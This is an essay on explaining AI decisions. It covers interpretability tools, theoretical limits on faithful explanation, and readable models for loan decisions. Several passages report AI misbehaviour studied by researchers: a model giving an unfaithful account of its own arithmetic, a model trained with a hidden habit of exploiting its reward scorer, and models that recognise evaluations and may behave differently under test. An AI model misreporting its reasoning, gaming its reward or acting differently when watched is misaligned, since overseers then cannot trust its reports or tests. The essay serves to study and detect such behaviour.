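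A trace by itself is a hypothesis, so a lot depends on the last stage. Atakishiyev and colleagues distinguish mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, from local explainability, which concerns the reasons for a single output. The two overlap in practice because much of the best-known tracing concerns one answer to one prompt.

### Breaking the activity into features

Single units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. One unit in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than units stores each concept as a pattern across many units, so each unit is part of many patterns.

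A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to recover those patterns. Researchers train it to describe each recorded activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. In its basic form, it works like this:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

*x̂* = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

Here *x* is the list of numbers recorded from the model, *x̂* is the rebuilt list, *d*ᵢ is the pattern for feature *i*, scaled to length 1, and *f*ᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Training adjusts *w*, *b*, *c* and *d* to make the loss small over many recordings. The first part of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding the list. The second part, weighted by λ, penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to zero.

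Suppose two units record the numbers (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the recording exactly with 3 of the first pattern and 4 of the second, at a penalty of 7λ. It could also use 5 of (0.6, 0.8) alone, at a penalty of 5λ, so the single pattern gives a lower loss. If λ is 1, though, reducing the strength from 5 to 4.5 lowers the loss further, to 4.75, because the error is 0.25 and the penalty is 4.5. The loss is therefore lowest when the reconstruction is slightly wrong. Some later designs avoid this by limiting the number of active features directly.

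The training loss does not require a feature to mean anything to a person. To interpret a feature, someone has to look at the texts on which it is most active and guess what they have in common. With millions of features, this is too much work for people, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to write a description of each feature and introduces five techniques for scoring the descriptions.

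### Attribution graphs

The best-known attempt to connect features into a chain of causes is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). It studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduces the method.

The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activity it receives, while a transcoder learns to imitate what part of the network does with that activity. The researchers could therefore swap the transcoder in for that part to get a "replacement model", a kind of surrogate model built from 30 million features.

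The replacement model does not match the original exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add error nodes, which stand for the difference between the two models and have no interpretation. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one word to another, without explaining where those patterns come from.

An attribution graph maps what happens in this corrected model on one prompt. Its nodes include the features, and its links show how much one feature raised or lowered another. Software removes the nodes and links that contribute little. The researchers then group related features by hand and label each group.

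In one example, the model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A shortcut runs alongside these two steps. The researchers tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the labels and groups before measuring any of these effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

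### How the model added 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can give the sum of 36 and 59 without writing any working. Lindsey and colleagues found two paths that run in parallel:

| Path | Features along the way | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | "Add something near 57", then "something near 36 plus something near 60" | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | "A number ending in 9", then "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" | The sum ends in 5 |

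Neither path gives the answer alone. But 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5, so together they are enough.

The feature for 6 plus 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and it is also active in texts that contain no sum. One is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the volume's date is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does what its label suggests, because 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

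The researchers also asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation and found the same set of features as before. The explanation is partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9, but the graph shows a rough estimate of the sum instead of a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues think the two differ because the model learns to add and to explain in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations people write, and people learn to carry the 1 at school.

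The explanation is plausible but, as far as the graph shows, unfaithful. Because the graph is incomplete, it gives stronger evidence for the two paths than against carrying. The part it leaves out could include a carrying step.

In another case, the trace matched the model's stated reasoning. Given a prompt about a pregnant woman with abdominal pain and high blood pressure, the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word did not appear in the prompt, and the model's written rationale also named it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about a loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. A model's explanation of its own answer can therefore be faithful, but the user cannot tell from the words alone whether it is.

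### How much a graph leaves out

All of these examples are successes that the researchers chose to report. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They give no exact figure for that fraction, and "satisfying" is their own judgment. They also found that the model often picks a rhyme before it writes the line leading up to it, but they found features for the planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or the transcoder failed to capture some of its plans.

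The replacement model may also reach the same output in a different way from the original. Experiments on the original can catch some of these errors, but fewer than one might expect. When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature, they hold the activity up to a chosen layer at the altered values. Direct effects before that layer then match the graph automatically, so a match there is no evidence that the graph is right. They rely most on changes in the model's final output, which don't have this problem.

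In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) tried to express the loss in terms of computing power. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true but that the conversion is hard to do well, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway. That guess seems reasonable for finding hypotheses, but less so for ruling out a cause, because the cause could lie in what the autoencoder fails to capture.

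### Judgment in naming features

Labeling a feature takes a lot of judgment. The most radical response is to do without the second network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples and that researchers can read most units directly. This is a change of mind for Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the original evidence for superposition in image models.

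From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the units' "poles" (a unit's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of units interpretable, but it studied a different model with weaker tools.

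If this is right, researchers could avoid many of the errors that a replacement model introduces. But they still have to decide what counts as one job, and Cammarata admits that the percentages depend on this and on how much weak activity is included. For example, one unit responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to sea voyages and steam engines, which could count as one job with offshoots or, by a stricter standard, as several jobs. An automated tool also assigned this unit some "unrelated" jobs because it analyzed only earlier words, while the unit often detects that "boat" comes next.

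testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replied that nobody outside the big laboratories knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on models with unpublished designs, though at least some of the work probably carries over.

The choice of label could matter a great deal in a loan case. Suppose a feature activates on descriptions of part-time work, career breaks and childcare. One analyst might label it "irregular employment" and another "probably a mother". Although both labels fit the same texts, only the second would alarm a regulator.

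### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Even with perfect labels, there may be no single correct circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's behaviour has a unique explanation by the standards researchers normally use. They studied networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from a proposed algorithm and looking for it in the network did not produce a unique explanation either, because several algorithms fitted the same network.

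The bank's rule shows how this can happen. It refuses exactly those applicants who have both a low income and high debt. Imagine a small network with two units, A and B, that each switch on for such applicants, and that refuses a loan if either is on. A researcher could delete either unit and still have a circuit that makes every decision correctly. The remaining unit could also be interpreted in two ways, as detecting that the applicant has both a low income and high debt, or as detecting that she has neither a good income nor low debt.

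The example also shows a weakness in the usual test. If the researcher switches off A in the full network, B still causes the refusal, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that A plays no part.

Some of this multiplicity comes from the network itself. The Dallas prompt had a two-step path and a shortcut, and a good explanation should mention both. It is more troubling when two accounts conflict and no experiment distinguishes between them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not be necessary if an explanation lets people predict and control the model. That standard suits a developer who only wants to change the model's behaviour. It is less helpful to someone who has asked why she was refused, because two accounts that predict equally well could give her different reasons.

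It is also unclear how far the result extends to large models. A function with two yes-or-no inputs has only four cases, so many explanations will fit all of them. A language model's inputs are far more varied, which should rule out more explanations, but it also has far more parts that could form competing circuits.

### Turning activity into text

These difficulties have changed what researchers aim for. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts, but that a complete account has proven difficult. Over the past year, the team has moved toward work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had already described a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

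Lindsey considers translating internal activity into text a more tractable goal. Text is also more convenient than the output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, which somebody has to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that these tools "don't speak for themselves".

The method in that summary comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes a short text *z* about it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error:

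loss = average of ‖*h* − reconstruction(*z*)‖²

The idea is that the reconstructor can rebuild the activation only if the text contains the information in it. The researchers score the reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. They first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text still leaves out a fair amount of the activation.

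The loss does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code that looks like English but means something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstruction worsened only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

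The researchers also tested whether the texts recovered facts that they already knew the activations should contain. Scores on five such tests improved during training, though some only a little. On a classification test, the version for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%.

In a harder test, the researchers edited the verbalizer's text to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. Given a first line about a man grabbing a carrot, Opus 4.6 tends to end the second line with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of that line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's internal activity. When they added it strongly enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings,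 but the change worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines.

#### Texts that are partly invented

The verbalizer also produces false claims. Given the activity from a passage about Korean historical records, its output included the false claim that the passage mentioned a particular royal chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring words. The overall rate of false claims was substantial and did not fall with training.

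They could measure this only for claims about the passage, which anyone can check, because there is no similar record of what the model was "thinking". It is sensible to assume that some of the verbalizer's claims about the model's thinking are made up too, and the rules for spotting errors may not work for them.

Researchers can sometimes check the verbalizer's texts with other methods. In one test, Opus 4.6 used a calculator rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and an attribution graph confirmed this. The texts also mentioned deception, but only at the word where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone, though a less careful reader could have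 inferred a plan to deceive from the same texts.

Some simpler tools return single words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which applies a fixed linear calculation at each layer to read out the concepts represented there. This calculation cannot produce a misleading narrative, but it returns some spurious words, which the new version filters out.

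Lindsey thinks tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. But they are increasingly needed, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

### What a developer, an auditor and an applicant could do with it

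Developers benefit most, because they have the model and can check a hypothesis against its training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the user mentioned vodka, which looked like the cause. But the verbalizer's texts referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led them to suspect training examples with a prompt translated into English and an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples. The OECD's argument that explanation helps people learn from a system's failures is convincing here, even though the explanation was partly unreliable.

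An auditor could use these tools to decide where to look. Anthropic trained a model with a hidden defect and asked four teams to find it. The model exploited known biases in the program that scored its answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave a version of this task to AI agents. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the root cause without seeing the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

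But the result depended on the layer. An autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model revealed some of the odd habits but not the scoring program behind them. So an auditor who finds no sign of discrimination at one layer can't conclude that the bank's model doesn't discriminate.

Auditors also need to know whether a model behaves normally while they test it. A model that recognises a fairness test might treat the invented applicants better than real ones. On 10 of 16 standard evaluations, the verbalizer's texts suggested in more than 5% of transcripts that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote anything to that effect. These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but the researchers warn against treating them as a measure of how suspicious the model actually was.

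All of this requires access to the model's activations, which a bank does not have if it rents a closed model over the internet. Some banks are interested anyway. In a podcast by Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Barclays analysts discuss their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability.

The refused applicant is in the weakest position. She may suspect that a language model judged her application and refused it because of her sex. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their texts reveal traits such as a user's gender when the context implies them, so an expert might find "female" in the model's activity even if the form never asked. This would show that the model represented her sex, but not that her sex affected the decision. To test that, the expert would have to suppress the feature and see whether the refusal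 became an approval. The expert should also try a random change of the same size, since any large disturbance might alter the decision.

If the form states her sex, changing the entry and rerunning the model is much easier than the internal test. The internal test is worth the trouble when the model infers her sex from many small clues, such as her first name, her job and a gap in her career, because nobody can be sure of changing them all.

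She could not run either test without the bank's cooperation, and an attribution graph would not meet the Court of Justice's demand for a concise and intelligible explanation. The graph would be most useful in her case as evidence for an expert, who would then have to explain the experiment's results to her in a few sentences.

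## Whether an explanation can be both short and complete

An expert's few sentences to the applicant would leave out nearly everything the model did. A longer report would leave out less, but she might never finish it. Suzuki and Wang prove that for a capable model on a complex task there is no way around this choice. They list four conditions that cannot all hold at once:

- The environment is complex, so the right outputs take a lot of information to describe, even for someone who knows the prompt.
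- The model performs well, which here means that it gives the right outputs a high probability.
- The explanation is interpretable. Suzuki and Wang don't try to define this. They use only the fact that an explanation has to be fairly short for a person to understand it.
- The explanation is completely faithful. Using a program fixed in advance, a computer can calculate from the explanation how likely the model is to give each possible output, as precisely as anyone likes.

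The last condition is far stricter than ordinary faithfulness, but an explanation can meet it if length doesn't matter. Anyone with a model's code and parameters already has a complete explanation in this sense. A model with a billion parameters, small by 2026 standards, typically takes up 16 billion bits. By Suzuki and Wang's estimate, a person reading day and night would read about 4 billion bits a year.

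### The inequality and why it holds

The theorem relates perplexity to Kolmogorov complexity. Perplexity measures how unlikely an output is under a model. It is 1 divided by the probability the model assigned to the output, so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity is the surprisal in bits, which is 3 for this word. The surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its words.

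The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. In the theorem, the program also receives the prompt. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because one line of code can print them. No program that prints a typical run of 5,000 coin flips is much shorter than the list of results.

The inequality is:

−log₂ *Q*(*y* | *x*) + *L*|*e*| + 2 log₂(*L*|*e*| + 1) ≥ *C*(*y* | *x*) + *c*

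Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an output, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives *y*, so the first term is the surprisal of the output under the model. The explanation *e* has |*e*| characters of at most *L* bits each. *C*(*y* | *x*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the output given the prompt, and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the prompt or the output.

To see why it holds, imagine sending *y* to a friend who already has the prompt:

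1. Send the explanation. Because it is completely faithful, your friend can calculate the model's probability for every possible output.
2. Send a code for *y*. A standard coding method gives likely outputs short codes, so an output with probability *Q* needs about −log₂ *Q* bits.
3. Your friend works out the same codes from the probabilities and looks up yours.

The explanation and the code together describe *y*, so they can't be shorter than the shortest possible description of it. The logarithmic term is the extra length needed to mark where the explanation ends, and the constant is the length of the fixed programs your friend needs.

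### How long a complete explanation has to be

Suppose an output needs 5,000 bits to describe and its surprisal under the model is 3,000 bits. If we ignore the constant, the logarithmic term covers about 22 of the remaining 2,000 bits, and the explanation has to supply the other 1,980 or so. At 7 bits per character, that is about 283 characters, or roughly fifty words, which is short enough for anyone to read.

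The result changes a great deal with the gap between the two numbers, even when the outputs are equally complex:

| Output that needs 5,000 bits to describe | Model's surprise | Minimum length of a complete explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A run of 5,000 fair coin flips | 5,000 bits | No minimum |
| The output in the example | 3,000 bits | 283 characters |
| A fixed random code that the model knows by heart | Almost 0 | 711 characters |

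For the coin flips, "every flip is fair" is a complete explanation of a perfect model, because nobody can predict the flips and the model needs no other information. The random code is just as long, but a model that reproduces it must contain the code, and so must a complete explanation. The theorem therefore restricts explanations only when a model must contain a lot of information to perform well, so a short explanation can be complete when an outcome is mostly luck.

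Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can measure this gap for a real system, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. They hypothesize that the gap is large for language, because programs did not write good text until large language models appeared. This is reasonable, although the failure to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists.

### What the theorem leaves open

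For the decision that the applicant cares about, the theorem's minimum length is close to zero, because "approve" or "refuse" takes only about one bit to describe. "The model refuses this application with a probability of 0.93" would count as a completely faithful explanation of its behaviour on her application, although it gives no reason. Suzuki and Wang point out that one can count the model's internal states as part of the output. The description then becomes much longer, and a complete explanation may have to be long too.

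The constant also matters more than the example suggests. It is negative, and its magnitude grows with the length of the program that interprets the explanation. A program that could interpret explanations in ordinary English would probably have to be a language model itself. If that model took up 16 billion bits, the inequality would place no limit on explanations of a 5,000-bit answer.

One can get around this by treating a huge number of prompts as one long prompt and their answers as one long output. With enough prompts the constant hardly matters, and the limit then applies to an explanation of everything the model does with them. This is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants a full account of a chatbot, but a refused applicant asks for much less.

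Suzuki and Wang also leave for future work the question of how good an incomplete explanation can be. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) had earlier proved that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, but the error could occur in one case in ten or only in a case that will never arise. Unlike the impossibility theorems for attribution, these results cover every kind of explanation, and partly for that reason they tell us little about any particular one.

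Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations are never completely faithful. This is probably right for chatbots. If a law demanded a complete and readable account of a chatbot, companies could only break the law or pretend to comply. But the assumption is too broad for all AI, because the bank's complete scoring rule fits on one line.

The conclusion could also blur the difference between an incomplete explanation and a false one. "Without the high debt, we would have approved the loan" omits most of the bank's rule, but it is true, and the bank can confirm it by running the model once. The theorem does not justify giving false reasons, so a regulator could accept partial explanations and still require companies to check every statement in them.

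### Models that people can read

Suzuki and Wang assume that users will rarely want to give up performance, so they must give up completeness instead. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for many important decisions people can have both performance and completeness if they stop using black boxes. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes.

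Part of the argument resembles the theorem. If a simple explanation matched a black box in every case, it could replace the black box. If a surrogate model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong about one person in ten, and a person who receives its explanation can't tell whether it is wrong about her. This objection is strong against surrogates but weaker against counterfactual explanations, which don't try to imitate the whole model and can be exactly true.

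More importantly, Rudin claims that replacing a black box with an interpretable model often loses no accuracy. Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for income and debt. The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that uses more than 130 factors and that courts in the United States use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin reports that a model with three if-then rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is just as accurate.

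A long list of factors also leaves more room for mistakes. If clerks mistyped 1% of the entries, most COMPAS forms would contain at least one error. A team that can interpret its model may also notice problems in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to much larger improvements.

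The bank's rule is a points-based score, one of the simplest kinds of readable model. The applicant's explanation is a list of all her deductions, with the joint 20 points on their own line.

A generalized additive model works in much the same way but replaces the fixed deductions with curves. For the bank, it could look like this:

score = *b* + *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(debt) + *f*₃(time in job) + *f*₁₂(income, debt)

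Here *b* is the starting score, and each *f* is a function the computer learns from past loans. The function for debt might stay flat up to 5,000 and then fall steadily. Anyone can graph it to see how any amount of debt affects the score. The last term adjusts the score for two inputs together, as the joint 20 points did. A strictly additive model has no such terms, but the explainable boosting machine, a popular modern version, automatically selects some pairs of inputs to include.

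*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls additive models highly interpretable only if they are simple enough. A model with dozens of curves and pairwise terms would take an auditor a long time to study, although an applicant would need to see only how much each term contributed to her own result.

### What a readable model costs in accuracy

A recent medical comparison supports Rudin. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten models could identify people who had ever had a heart attack, using answers from 442,067 people in an American health survey. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who had a heart attack above a random person who did not, so guessing scores 0.5.

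An explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, logistic regression (a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes) scored 0.8405, and the best black-box model scored 0.8440. The boosting machine took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while the best black-box model took about 19 minutes.

The choice of inputs affected the scores far more than the choice of model. Two of the original inputs, a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, were likely to be consequences of heart trouble. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05, roughly fifty times the difference between the boosting machine and the best black box. As with the coin flips, if survey answers contain only limited information about who has had a heart attack, a more complicated model can't predict much better than a simple one.

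The researchers could also see how the boosting machine used a person's sex. With a single threshold, it detected 89.0% of the men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of the women's. They reduced the gap to about one percentage point by editing the model's curves and adjusting the starting scores for men and women. But separate thresholds for men and women, which can also be used with a black box, worked about as well. The clearer benefit was seeing how sex combined with age, general health and smoking in the model.

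Simple models do less well in broader comparisons. *TabAbax* (2026) reports results for 41 methods on 142 data sets, rating them by Elo, a chess rating system based on how often each method beats the others. According to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a method with a 400-point lead is expected to win about 91% of the time. At sorting cases into classes, the best linear models were about 457 points behind the leader, which by the same formula should beat them on about 93% of data sets. At predicting numbers, they were 704 points behind, and the leader should beat them on about 98%.

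Elo ignores the size of a win, so a method that is always slightly better can get a very high rating. But these wins were often large. On the classification tasks, the average gap to the best method for each data set was 31% for the best linear models and 10% for the leader.

*XNNTab* (2025) shows how much the loss in performance varies. It compares models on seven data sets using macro F1, a score that weights each class equally and has a maximum of 1.

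| Comparison | Readable model | Best black box |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks, AUROC (Bin Tareaf and colleagues) | Boosting machine, 0.843 | 0.844 |
| 98 classification data sets, Elo (*TabAbax*) | Linear, 949 | 1,405 |
| 44 data sets with numbers to predict, Elo (*TabAbax*) | Linear, 793 | 1,498 |
| Data set with the smallest gap for logistic regression, macro F1 (*XNNTab*) | Logistic regression, 0.701 | 0.716 |
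| Data set with the largest gap for logistic regression, macro F1 (*XNNTab*) | Logistic regression, 0.358; decision tree, 0.932 | 0.974 |

In the last row, most of the apparent loss in performance from using a readable model comes from choosing the wrong one. A decision tree, which applies a series of simple tests to the inputs, recovers nearly all of that loss. But a tree is readable only if it is small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) limited its trees to six levels of tests because deeper ones typically have hundreds or thousands of branching points.

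Results from Billa and colleagues also suggest that the Elo ratings exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. They compared 16 methods they considered interpretable, nine for predicting numbers and seven for yes-or-no questions, on 216 data sets. Linear models were among the worst at predicting numbers, while explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were the best. On yes-or-no questions, the boosting machines led only slightly. The 41 methods in *TabAbax* include no additive models, such as explainable boosting machines, so its ratings compare the best black boxes with some of the weakest readable models. But Billa and colleagues tested no black boxes, so their study doesn't show how much of the gap an explainable boosting machine would close.

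Older evidence may also overstate how well simple models perform. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by David Hand, by then more than 15 years old, that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Black-box models have improved since. In *TabArena* (2025), the best method had an Elo rating of 1,569, and linear models reached 919. By October 2026, the top rating on that benchmark was 1,957. Elo ratings depend on which methods are included, so the two top ratings are only roughly comparable, but several of the new leaders are large networks that did not exist when Rudin wrote.

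### Judging the OECD's concession

The OECD is right that explainability may reduce accuracy for some systems. It says this is because developers may have to use fewer variables, but that is only one reason. The boosting machine in the heart study used all 37 inputs that the black boxes used. An additive model mainly restricts how inputs combine, so it loses more accuracy the more those combinations matter. On tabular data, the loss ranges from almost nothing to unacceptable, and developers can measure it by training both kinds of model on the same records.

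A bank can meet a requirement to explain without using a simple model. It can keep its black-box model, with no loss of accuracy, and give counterfactual explanations, but these explanations are incomplete.

The contributors on the OECD's website suggest that slightly lower accuracy may be acceptable in high-stakes fields if decisions become much easier to understand. This can be a reasonable trade, but a bank that decides 100,000 applications a year will make 1,000 more mistakes for each percentage point of accuracy it gives up. Some of the people it misjudges will be able to read the rule and get the mistake corrected. Others will find no error to report, because their data is right and the bank applied the rule correctly, but the rule is too crude for their case. Where the measured difference in accuracy is as small as in the heart study, it's hard to see what a bank or a hospital gains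 from a black box, apart from secrecy. Rudin notes that secrecy can be profitable, since few customers would pay for each prediction from three rules that they could apply themselves.

### Where simple models are not an option

All of these comparisons use tables, in which each column already means something. In a photograph, one pixel's brightness means nothing by itself, so a points-based score has nothing sensible to add up. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. But she argues that developers can still build some forms of it into the networks without losing accuracy. The outputs of such a network would be easier to question than those of an ordinary one, but the network would still be too large to write out on a page.

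Language tasks are harder still, because no points-based score can answer a letter or summarise a contract. People who want these services have to accept a model whose workings they cannot follow, but they do not have to let it make every decision. Suppose the bank's applicants send payslips and letters, and a language model extracts their income, debts and time in the job. The bank could show each applicant the extracted figures, let her correct them, and then apply its points-based rule. Nobody could fully explain how the model extracted the figures, but she could check them against her documents. The explanation of the decision would then be both short and complete.

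## Human-like answers and grounded understanding

A bank's language model can explain a refusal in the same words that a loan officer would use. An applicant who reads them may assume that the model weighed her case as an officer would, and that it knows what a debt is. Neither follows from the wording. There are three separate questions here:

- Is the model competent? A competent model judges correctly who will repay.
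- Are its words grounded? If they are, "debt" in its output refers to money that somebody owes, whether or not anyone reads it that way.
- Is its explanation faithful to what actually produced the output?

### Why the answers sound human

A language model learns by predicting the next word of text that people wrote. The training penalty for each word is

loss = −log P(next word | words so far)

Training adjusts the model's probabilities to match what people write, so it learns to give the reasons people usually give. Developers then usually train it on people's ratings of its answers, which also favours answers people find natural.

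This training would produce human-like answers whether or not the model works like a person, so the answers are weak evidence of how it works. Different processes can give identical answers. The bank in the loan example adds up points and refuses anyone who scores below 50. Another bank could refuse everyone with both a low income and high debt, without calculating a score. The two banks would make the same decision for all eight combinations of marks, so nobody could tell them apart by their decisions. But the explanation "you scored 35 and needed 50" would be true only at the first bank.

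In *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues further trained a Llama language model to imitate human choices, using psychology experiments written out as text. The data covered more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than psychologists' existing models did, and it still worked when the researchers changed the story around a task. Its internal activity also became more similar to human brain activity. This is some evidence about how the model reaches its choices, though two systems can have correlated activity and still compute differently.

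Critics reply that prediction is not a theory of the mind. *Centaur: A Model without a Theory*, by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, reported that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually manage about seven. We should expect a model that works like a person to differ from one that has only learned to match people's choices on tests unlike the experiments it learned from, so this result is relevant even though a defender could say the test is too far from those experiments. Centaur may still help psychologists plan experiments, since they can try a design on it before recruiting anyone.

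The OECD has mostly compared AI with people by performance. The OECD's *As language models and generative AI take the world by storm*, a 2023 post, calls language models statistical predictors of the next word and their outputs "seemingly intelligent and human-like". An annex to the OECD paper on language models, published at the same time, lists four theories of how children learn language:

- Skinner thought that they imitate their parents or caregivers.
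- Chomsky thought that the structure of the brain naturally allows them to learn it.
- Piaget thought that they must understand a concept before they can acquire the language that expresses it.
- Bruner thought that they can learn language only by interacting with other people.

The OECD suggests taking these theories into account when developing systems that closely mimic human performance, but it does not discuss what they imply about meaning. If Piaget or Bruner was right, a model that learns only from text learns language in a way that no child could, however well it performs. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, compare AI with human abilities on nine five-level scales, including language, vision and problem solving. Such scales mainly measure competence, so a high rating would not show that a system reaches its answers as a person does.

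### Searle, Harnad and the octopus

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the reply the rules prescribe, and passes it back. The people outside think he knows Chinese, but he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this, and that running a program therefore cannot be enough for understanding.

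A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, yet still not understand Chinese. This answer works only if the man would notice any understanding that his rule-following produced. People who think that understanding comes from the right organisation can deny that he would, since no single brain cell understands what the person is thinking. Either way, Searle assumes that the answers are perfect, so his argument gives no reason to expect computers to fail at any task.

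In 1990, Stevan Harnad posed a more specific question, the symbol grounding problem, which asks how symbols can have a meaning of their own when they connect only to other symbols. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would face this problem, because every word they looked up would lead only to more words they didn't know. Harnad's solution was to link symbols to the senses, through stored traces of the shapes that objects project onto a sensor and of the features that distinguish one category of object from another.

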